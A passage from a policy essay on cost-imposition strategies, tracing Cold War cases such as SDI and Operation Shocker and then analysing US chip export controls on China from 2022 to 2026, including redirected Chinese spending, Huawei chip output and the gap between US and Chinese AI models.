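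Soviet leaders nevertheless worried about SDI for years, partly for a reason that few Americans had considered. Westwick shows that they feared lasers in orbit could hit targets on the ground with almost no warning. American physicists who studied the question in 1986 told the State Department that such weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones. Soviet officials judged what the technology could do, and American assurances about its purpose did not satisfy them. To predict the Soviet reaction, an American planner would have had to foresee that Soviet officials would see a threat the United States did not intend.

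At least one expensive Soviet project failed. In 1987 the Soviet Union launched Polyus, an 80-ton test craft for a space-based laser. Mikhail Gorbachev had forbidden any test of the system in orbit because it would have undermined his campaign to ban space weapons. A faulty sensor left the craft pointing the wrong way when it fired its engines, and it fell into the South Pacific. But Polyus belonged to the Skif programme, which began before SDI, so SDI accounts for only part of the waste.

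SDI also made it harder for the United States to get other things it wanted. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union offered large concessions on offensive weapons and then withdrew them when Reagan refused to limit missile defence. Podvig concludes that SDI seriously complicated arms control and did not help to end the Cold War.

Whatever Moscow actually spent, Gorbachev may have made peace because he expected a future arms race to be ruinous. Lazzari (2008) considers this narrower version of the popular account in *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*. He thinks SDI gave Gorbachev a strong incentive to negotiate, alongside an economic crisis, domestic politics and other Western actions, but that Gorbachev would most likely have sought an end to the conflict without it. He therefore calls SDI a secondary factor. Podvig gives it less credit and relies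 more on internal Soviet documents. Even if Lazzari is right, the effect he describes is closer to deterrence than to diversion, because it comes from a rival's decision not to spend.

### Operation Shocker

The United States can also try to misdirect a rival's scientists by lying to them, as it did in Operation Shocker, which the journalist David Wise described in *Cassidy's Run* (2000). In 1959 the FBI arranged for Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant, to attract the attention of Soviet military intelligence. He worked as a double agent for more than 20 years and passed over 4,500 pages of classified documents to Moscow.

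In the 1960s the army posted Cassidy to Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, its centre for chemical weapons research. Chemists there had tried to develop a nerve agent called GJ but could not make it stable. Cassidy gave his Soviet contacts papers implying that the chemists had succeeded. The planners aimed from the start to make Soviet laboratories waste time and money trying to copy the result.

Wise documents the deception in detail, but its effect on Soviet research is conjecture. The Soviet Union already had a large nerve-agent programme and would have continued it without Cassidy's help. Moscow paid him and the operation hundreds of thousands of dollars for the documents, a trivial sum for a state. Any further loss depends on whether Soviet chemists pursued GJ, for how long, and what they would otherwise have worked on.

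Wise suggested that the false leads may have encouraged the Soviet Union to develop deadlier agents. From the 1970s, Soviet chemists produced the Novichok family of nerve agents, one of which poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. The timing is consistent with Wise's suggestion, but also with the simpler explanation that an established programme kept making progress. No known Soviet document links Novichok to Cassidy's papers.

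Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, described a similar risk in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000. He wrote that American intelligence had also used double agents to suggest that the United States was secretly keeping biological weapons after President Nixon renounced them in 1969. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme in the 1970s, despite signing a treaty that banned such weapons, and Garthoff thought the deception might have contributed. This is also conjecture, but it is more worrying because a Soviet official who believed the lie would have had a reason to break the treaty.

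During the operation, the United States gave away some genuine secrets to make the false ones credible, and two FBI agents died in a plane crash while following one of the Soviet spies. The planners also took the risk that chemists trying to copy an imaginary weapon might discover a real one. Provoking an adversary to spend on bunkers doesn't carry that risk, because bunkers are useless for attacking anyone.

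### Remembered successes and missing failures

Failed attempts at cost imposition are hard to find. Ekman observes that Secretaries of Defense do not advertise failures in their annual reports to Congress. Those reports supplied several of the best-known successes, including Weinberger's figure for Soviet missiles. Historians have struggled to assemble even successful examples, and failures are harder to recognise. A rival that did nothing may leave no event to write about, and the historian has to know what the government intended and what the rival would have done otherwise.

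Ekman gives an example of a rival that did not respond. When he was writing in 2014, American submarines could move freely in Chinese coastal waters and would have been a grave danger to China in a war, yet China was making no major investment in ways to hunt them. Buying submarines to drain China's budget would have failed. Nobody records this as a failed strategy because the United States wanted the submarines for other reasons.

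American accounts also cover the costs the United States imposed on others more than the costs others imposed on it. By the end of 2012 China had more than 1,100 short-range ballistic missiles opposite Taiwan. One American THAAD battery, which could shoot down such missiles over a small area, cost about $800 million, and a mass attack could overwhelm it. The commander of US air forces in the Pacific said in 2013 that his command was "losing the cost imposition fight". Including this case among the others would make cost imposition look just as powerful, but less like a special American skill.

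Because the Soviet Union collapsed, any burden the United States placed on it can look like a cause of the collapse. The Competitive Strategies office planned 15 to 20 years ahead, but the Soviet Union disappeared about five years after the office began work. Nobody can tell from this whether the Soviets would have adapted to the strategy, as they adapted to SDI, or whether the costs would have kept rising.

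The German case gives the best evidence that diversion can be large enough to matter in battle. Allied investigators could inspect factories and seize records within months of the fighting, and the fighter aircraft and guns defending German cities clearly could not be used elsewhere. But by 1944 Germany had few spare resources and could not postpone its defence. A wealthy state in peacetime can raise taxes, borrow or wait, so Klein's estimate of up to a third can't be used to predict how much such a state would divert.

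Most governments never get evidence this good in time to use it. Podvig's account of the 1985 Soviet decisions rests on papers that became available only decades later. During the contest, the side imposing costs usually has to estimate a secretive rival's spending, and the officials making the estimate may benefit from calling their programme a success.

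## Chip export controls: how much Chinese spending they redirected

Chinese spending on chips is easier to track in real time than the Soviet response to SDI was, because Beijing announces the size of its chip funds, Chinese companies file accounts and patents, and Nvidia reports its sales to China. These records show roughly how much China has spent, but measuring the effect of the American controls also requires an estimate of what China would have spent without them.

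### The controls from October 2022 to November 2026

The Biden administration introduced the main controls, which cover the best chips from Nvidia, AMD and other US companies, on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called them a landmark in US-China relations. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists three goals: to deny China high-end chips, to keep it from designing and making its own, and to keep it from building advanced chipmaking machines. The second and third goals were meant to stop China from developing substitutes, however much it spent on them.

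The Biden administration then tightened the controls twice. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced updated limits on chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. In December 2024, the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* announced further controls to limit China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI.

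In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Trump administration also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating US export rules, which put pressure on China's substitute for US chips as well.

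Policy on Nvidia's less advanced chips then changed several times. The administration banned the H20, designed to comply with earlier limits, and later allowed it again. Beijing effectively halted those sales around August 2025, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change official on 15 January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists terms including case-by-case review, independent testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number that go to American customers.

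Beijing then blocked most of the sales that Washington had just allowed. Customs officials told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but no chips had shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. But in the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to Chinese customers, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

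The day before, the Commerce Department had released its rule on chips that Chinese companies use abroad without owning them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre's operator will not name its customers, the rule treats the supplier as knowing about a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

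The rule took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

As of early December 2026, Chinese companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's newest chips. They can buy the H200 only if both governments agree, and Nvidia is not shipping it. They can rent large amounts of advanced computing power abroad only from licensed suppliers. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. Trump has suggested that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. IBTimes UK's *China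 Threatens Retaliation* reported that China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" in response to the November rule. But China's account of the Trump–Xi meeting two days later did not mention chips.

### State funds, subsidies and tax breaks

China's national chip fund has raised money in three rounds, reported at $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. According to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), the third round went towards SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, and domestic makers of chipmaking equipment. These figures are the announced sizes of investment funds and do not show how much the funds spent in any year. The state may also get some of the money back if the investments do well.

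Estimates of total support are even less useful for measuring change. A 2026 CSIS article puts public funding for the Chinese chip industry since 2014 and 2015 at about $150 billion, but The Diplomat's *China Boosts Semiconductor Subsidies as US Tightens Restrictions* (2023) had already put Chinese chip subsidies at no less than $150 billion in 2022. Taken at face value, the two estimates would mean that China had spent nothing more on chips since the controls began, which is clearly wrong. Either they count different things or the later one repeats an old number.

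The Diplomat also reports that China increased its tax credit for chip research by 20 percent in September 2023, almost a year after the first controls. The timing is consistent with a response to the controls, but the credit's cost depends on how much research companies do, and some of the money would go to research they had already planned.

Reports sometimes credit the controls with spending they cannot have caused. DigiTimes, citing the *South China Morning Post*, describes 12.1 billion yuan ($1.75 billion) of subsidies to 190 listed chip companies in 2022 as an effort to fill the gap left by US restrictions. The October controls were in force for less than three months of that year, although the US had already restricted Huawei and some other companies.

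Large transactions can also look like new investment. In January 2026 SMIC moved to buy the rest of its Beijing subsidiary for $5.8 billion. The purchase changes who owns the factories but diverts almost no engineers, machines or electricity from other uses.

Local governments spend money too, but nobody seems to have a reliable total. A Shanghai state investment company is backing Biren, which designs AI chips to replace Nvidia's and AMD's. Zhejiang province has set five-year targets for designing and making advanced chips and equipment, but these can't be counted as spending.

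The controls may have had a clearer effect on what the Chinese government funds than on how much it spends. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* says that Beijing used to concentrate on chip manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would remain available. Beijing now spends much more on research into chip design and production. It would have had less reason to make that change if it had still expected to buy foreign tools.

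### How much would Beijing have spent anyway?

China's first fund and its goal of self-reliance are older than the export controls, so any estimate of how much spending the controls redirected depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The 2024 fund is an example.

| Assumed size of the 2024 fund without the controls | Baseline | Extra money |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the 2014 fund | $22 billion | $25.5 billion |
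| Same as the 2019 fund | $29 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Same percentage growth as from 2014 to 2019 | $38.2 billion | $9.3 billion |
| As large as it actually was | $47.5 billion | None |

The second and third rows are probably the most natural choices, but the 2019 fund may already be partly a response to the 2018 ZTE case. An earlier baseline is therefore better for measuring the effect of all American chip restrictions, but not for measuring the effect of the October 2022 controls alone.

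China had another reason to spend more in 2024. Its Made in China 2025 programme aimed for the country to make 70 percent of its chips domestically by the end of 2025, but it reached only about 30 percent. This shortfall might have led the government to enlarge the fund even without US export controls.

CSIS makes a better case that the controls affected Chinese customers. Beijing had spent decades pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave those companies their own reason to switch, since Washington could cut off their foreign supply at any time. If CSIS is right, the controls should have changed companies' purchases more than spending by the government's chip funds.

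### Purchases of domestic chips

The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion over the same period, according to Jordamøn, whose newsletter is strongly critical of the controls. Large orders for Huawei's chips from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba pushed prices up by roughly 20 percent, so some of the money went to higher prices rather than more chips.

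Some of this demand comes from government orders. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Shanghai and other cities have begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from domestic suppliers. The cost of such rules, which does not appear as spending in any budget, is the difference between what a buyer's money gets from a Chinese supplier and what it would have bought from a foreign one.

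Orders for Nvidia's H200 show how much Chinese companies wanted to spend on AI chips. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) puts Chinese orders for 2026 at more than $54 billion, which exceeds the entire third national fund. Nvidia had only 700,000 of the chips in stock, worth about $19 billion at the reported price of $27,000 each, so the orders overstate what Chinese companies could have spent at once. Even $19 billion is more than Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year.

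Beijing's own import ban was the direct obstacle to these purchases, so whether the US controls helped redirect the spending depends on why Beijing imposed the ban. Jordamøn argues that repeated American reversals taught Chinese planners not to rely on US chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had hoped that selling the H200 would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and discourage them from developing their own. If Jordamøn is right, past controls can keep redirecting Chinese money even after Washington relaxes them, and new sales may do little to stop it.

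### Smuggling, renting and rewriting software

With smuggled chips, only the premium over the ordinary price counts as diverted, because the buyer would have paid the rest anyway. Court cases rarely help measure this premium. In one case, Singapore charged three men with fraud over $390 million of servers containing banned Nvidia chips. The men had bought the servers from Dell and Supermicro, and the servers then went to Malaysia. The $390 million is what the sellers received. If, hypothetically, the final buyers in China had paid 50 percent more, the premium would have been $195 million, and most of it would have gone to the middlemen.

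Estimating China's total spending on smuggled chips would require the number of chips and their average resale price, and traders hide both. In 2024, the *New York Times* found vendors in Shenzhen who reported selling hundreds or thousands of restricted chips, but a market visit is not enough to estimate nationwide sales.

Evading the controls can also be cheap. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make about 2 million pieces of silicon for its Ascend chips. TSMC presumably charged close to its usual price, so Huawei may have paid little extra.

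The extra burden of renting chips abroad is equally hard to measure, because it depends on what a company would have done otherwise. A company that would have preferred to own its chips may pay more per hour of use, send its data abroad and risk losing access, but one that would have rented anyway has lost nothing. The November rule will probably increase the burden on the largest users, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured the effect.

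Switching to domestic chips also takes up engineers' time, since software written for Nvidia's chips needs work before it runs well on Huawei's. This diverts resources from AI development more directly than any other part of switching. Companies do not normally report this time separately. If a company put 200 engineers on the task for a year at $150,000 each, it would spend $30 million, which is tiny compared with its chip purchases. But if those engineers would otherwise have been improving its AI models, the delay might cost the company far more than their wages.

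### Comparing exposed firms with unexposed ones

Economists have tried to solve the baseline problem by comparing Chinese firms affected by American restrictions with similar unaffected firms. Both groups face the same national economy and most of the same government policies, so a difference that appears only after the restriction is more likely to be its effect. The estimated effect still includes any special help Beijing gave the affected firms. Including that help is reasonable if it was a response to the restriction, but misleading if Beijing had already planned it.

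The most detailed study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines an older rule, the limits the US imposed in 2007 on goods that could help China's military. The Commerce Department first proposed controlling 77 product categories, then dropped 18. The study uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

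| Outcome for exposed firms | Change relative to unexposed firms |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications on controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Inventors who filed patents | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

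The firms could not fully replace the controlled goods with purchases from other countries, and they spent more on research. They also filed more patents in fields unrelated to those goods, so they did more than copy what they could no longer buy. Privately owned firms accounted for most of the increase. The sample had too few state-owned firms to show whether they behaved differently.

The rise in research spending is less certain than the table suggests. When Liu and colleagues matched each exposed firm with a similar unexposed one, the rise was no longer statistically significant, though the increases in patents and inventors remained significant. Another method, which needed complete records and so covered far fewer firms, showed a significant rise in research spending but not in total patents.

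Chinese companies that supplied the controlled products increased their patent applications on controlled technologies by 361 percent compared with other suppliers. This was an increase of only 0.07 applications per firm per year, from about 0.02. The study had to identify suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule, so some of them may have become suppliers because of it.

Later studies mostly look at the Entity List, which restricts almost all US exports to the firms it names. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing cut a firm's revenue by 58 percent, its employment by 33 percent and its assets by 36 percent. It did not make firms noticeably more likely to fail. Of 1,227 listed Chinese firms, only 149 had enough data for the analysis. Those 149 averaged about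 640 employees, so the results may not apply to a company as large as Huawei. Albertson and colleagues also could not tell whether listed firms had moved business to new companies under other names, in which case the same owners would still be earning some of the lost revenue.

A firm that loses more than half its revenue may have little left for extra research. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) compared listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found that listing did not increase research spending, either in total or as a share of revenue. But Albertson and colleagues cite several studies finding that listed firms filed more patents and devoted a larger share of revenue to research. That share can rise without any extra spending. If revenue falls by 58 percent and the research budget stays the same, research takes up 2.4 times as large a share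 as before.

The evidence from patents also conflicts. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared 182 firms listed by 2021 with similar firms from a sample of about 28,000. The listed firms filed fewer patents afterwards, and other inventors cited those patents less often. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. The decline was smaller for firms that had started with more patents.

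Cao and colleagues also found that Chinese firms' patents rose modestly in fields that supply knowledge to the restricted fields, and fell in fields that depend on them. This fits with the rise among suppliers after 2007. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, similarly found that American suppliers stopped selling to the restricted firms, which then formed links with Chinese and other non-American suppliers. A restriction can therefore shrink the firm it names while sending money to that firm's new suppliers.

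The 2007 rule and the Entity List had different effects, perhaps because the Entity List took more away from firms. Firms hit by the 2007 rule lost particular inputs but kept almost all their sales, so they had a reason to do research and the money for it. A firm on the Entity List could lose a large part of its business. The chip controls probably have both effects. A cloud company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips still has its customers, but a chip designer that cannot use TSMC may lose its main product.

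Two studies look at whole product lines or technologies instead of individual firms. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the fields that US policy targeted, compared with other fields, while applications from Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly. It also suggests that Chinese firms filed fewer patents abroad because they expected to sell less in the United States, so a drop in those filings can reflect a smaller market as well as less research.

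*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission paper, uses monthly trade data to study American measures against all Chinese buyers of particular chip products. US chip exports fell, but exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. So some of the redirected money went to foreign machines rather than Chinese research.

None of these studies estimates how much Chinese spending the 2022 controls redirected in total. The 2007 rule covered different goods at a time when China's chip industry was much smaller, and the Entity List covers companies in many industries. Applying the 49 percent increase in research spending to today's Chinese chip sector would therefore be guesswork.

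### Where the money came from

The clearest sacrifice is in AI development, where companies get less computing power for their money and their engineers lose time adapting software. Like the burdens FDD lists, these losses mostly add to the controls' direct effect.

Firms hit by the 2007 rule had 5.7 percent less capital than the comparison firms, though they did more research. They may have paid for the research partly by buying fewer machines and buildings. But they may also have had less use for new machines once they could not import the parts that go with them, and the study does not separate these explanations.

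Studies of Russia suggest that when a government supports companies under sanctions, other companies may bear some of the cost. Albertson and colleagues summarize research showing that after the Western sanctions of 2014, the Russian government supported the targeted firms with subsidies, contracts and loans, while other Russian firms had more trouble borrowing. If China's state banks have similarly favored chipmakers, some of the cost has fallen on ordinary businesses that could not get credit. By Schelling's reasoning, diverting money from those businesses would do little for US security.

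Investors may also supply new money. One study that Albertson and colleagues cite found that American sanctions made Chinese subsidies more effective, because being put on a sanctions list acted as a signal that helped firms raise funds. These firms could expand without the government cutting other spending, although the investors would otherwise have invested their money elsewhere.

Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know whether the money for the national funds came from civilian programmes, the military or new borrowing. Even the highest estimate in the fund table, $25.5 billion, is only about $5 billion a year if spent over five years. A government as large as China's could raise that much without visibly cutting other spending. The People's Liberation Army may even gain, since the fund pays for factories whose chips the army could use.

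## Chip export controls: what the redirected spending produced

The money China spent supporting its chipmakers was a loss only to the extent that it would have bought more elsewhere. Domestic chips are weaker than Nvidia's, which is a loss today. Huawei's income from selling them may pay for better chips, but probably not for years.

### What Chinese companies get for their money

Huawei's most powerful AI chip in 2026 is the Ascend 950. Epoch AI rates it at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and assumes that the better of the two Ascend 950 versions, the 950DT, sells for about $20,000.

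How much computing power a buyer loses depends on which Nvidia chip it would have bought instead. For $100 million, a company could buy 5,000 of these Huawei chips, which together would do as much arithmetic as 2,500 H100s. The same money would buy 3,700 of Nvidia's H200s at the reported price of $27,000, and each H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic. The Huawei buyer therefore gets about a third less computing power than it would from H200s. It gets about 70 percent less than it would from Nvidia's B300s, which cost roughly $40,000 each and which the controls keep it from buying.

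A company that only wants to run existing models may lose fairly little by switching from the B300 to the 950DT, while one that wants to train a new model loses a lot. To answer a user's question, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so the speed of its memory can matter more than the speed of its arithmetic. On paper, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, though this comparison leaves out the advantage Nvidia gets from its better software.

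Chinese companies also can't get as many chips as they want. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip production shows how much Huawei depends on memory from other sources.

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
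| Ascend 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million chips is nearly double the 800,000 that Huawei made in 2025. But only 16 percent of the 1.5 million use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

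The next table gives each company's output as the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The later rows are forecasts, and the last row compares Huawei's output in 2030 with Nvidia's in 2028.

| Scenario | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, memory from all sources | 0.88 million | 23 million | Under 4% |
| 2028, only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |
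| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled memory | About 11 million | Nearly 100 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese memory production | 12–18 million | Nearly 100 million | 12–18% |

Epoch AI considers the smuggling scenario implausible because it would require more than $40 billion of memory in one year. The table leaves out Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers, which compete with Huawei for the same memory.

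### Factories and chipmaking tools

Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their monthly production of advanced wafers, the silicon discs they cut into chips, from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the plan in July, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. If the factories meet that target, the redirected spending will have produced a very large industry.

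Making more wafers will not by itself make the chips much better. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, which print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC must instead build up each pattern in several passes on older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain that far behind until at least 2030. UDN reports estimates that China needs at least ten years, and possibly fifty, to match today's EUV machines.

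China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has started producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the HBM3 CXMT makes is usable.

Much of the money also still goes abroad. Feith (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute, complained in testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*, that China continues to buy enormous volumes of chipmaking equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. He wants to close that gap in the controls because the equipment will let China make its own chips later. Some of China's new capacity is therefore a result of that gap, and is weak evidence of whether Chinese toolmakers could replace foreign ones.

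### Total compute and the gap between models

Estimates of China's total compute range from about a seventh to a sixteenth of America's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that the United States has 16 times as much compute as China. These estimates use different methods, and nobody can count smuggled and rented chips precisely. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third in the newsletter's April estimate, which used an earlier model.

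ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an IFP estimate that China has access to compute equivalent to 4.6 million H100s and would have 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 percent of it from chips designed in the United States. Chips rented abroad make up 2.8 million of the 2027 figure. IFP made this forecast while calling for the kind of limits on renting that Washington adopted in November. If the new rule stopped all of that renting and nothing replaced it, the forecast would fall to 6 million.

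Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. Since 2023, they have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own test results had suggested about two. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

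After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. But a joint British and American government evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks.

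By late November the gap had widened again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that a recent change in the index accounts for a little of the difference, and estimates that China's lag could grow to nine months.

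Good Chinese models are weak evidence that China's spending on domestic chips has produced good chips, because Chinese laboratories can also rent American chips and copy American models through distillation. ChinaTalk cites an analysis that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, which could only have rented or smuggled the chips. Researchers estimate that China should be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, but the actual gap is about six and a half months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* cites an IFP estimate that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, which would be enough to explain the difference. IFP compares the effect to having four times as many chips.

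### A costly handicap or a protected market?

Feith and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argue that the controls put a heavy burden on China and keep it behind. Feith relies mainly on evidence about compute, citing estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also points to complaints about chip shortages from Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, and to the trouble Chinese buyers take to smuggle chips. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, has called the controls "incredibly successful".

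Huawei has grown faster than most people expected without gaining on Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, considered what would happen if Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. But the article had calculated that even such fast growth would leave Huawei with only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate for that year is just under 4 percent.

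On the opposite reading, the controls created a lasting competitor to the United States by giving Chinese chipmakers a captive market. China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, and Hindustan Times cites a forecast by the bank UBS that it will reach nearly 90 percent in 2028. Huawei's customers also help it improve. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before the launch of DeepSeek's V4 model, and that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to it.

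Market share overstates China's progress. Suppose the country buys 100 chips, 40 of them from Chinese companies. If imports fell from 60 to 4 and domestic production did not grow, the domestic share would rise to 91 percent, but the country would be buying only 44 chips. UBS may well be right about the share while Chinese AI companies remain very short of compute.

Industry statements need similar care. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that domestic chip companies had largely overcome the American limits on compute, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But Huawei's leading chip that year contained silicon made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was more modest. He told investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind, that their hardware and software are fine, and that the only problem is that China can't make enough of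 them. He expects the shortage to ease considerably in about five years. Epoch AI is less positive about the software, noting that DeepSeek had to go back to Nvidia after failing to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

Beijing also helped create the protected market. UDN reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor. Feith, like FDD, thinks Beijing would have sought self-reliance even without the controls, and he lists industries that China came to lead without comparable American controls, such as solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail. But those examples are also a reason to doubt that Chinese chips will stay behind, because Chinese companies in each of those industries became among the best in the world.

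Both readings may be right about different periods. Until about 2028, shortages of memory and advanced tools make it very hard for Huawei to catch up, however much China spends. After 2030, new factories and perhaps a Chinese EUV machine could change that. One forecast in an online discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, partly because American data centres may run short of electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise only from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031.

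CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reverses the two periods. It argues that in the short run China can gather smuggled, modified and domestic chips into a few clusters large enough to match American training runs, but that by 2030 a single leading model might need millions of chips, and such improvised clusters would no longer be enough. So far China does not seem to have matched even current American clusters with its own chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which cost an estimated $6.4 billion, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

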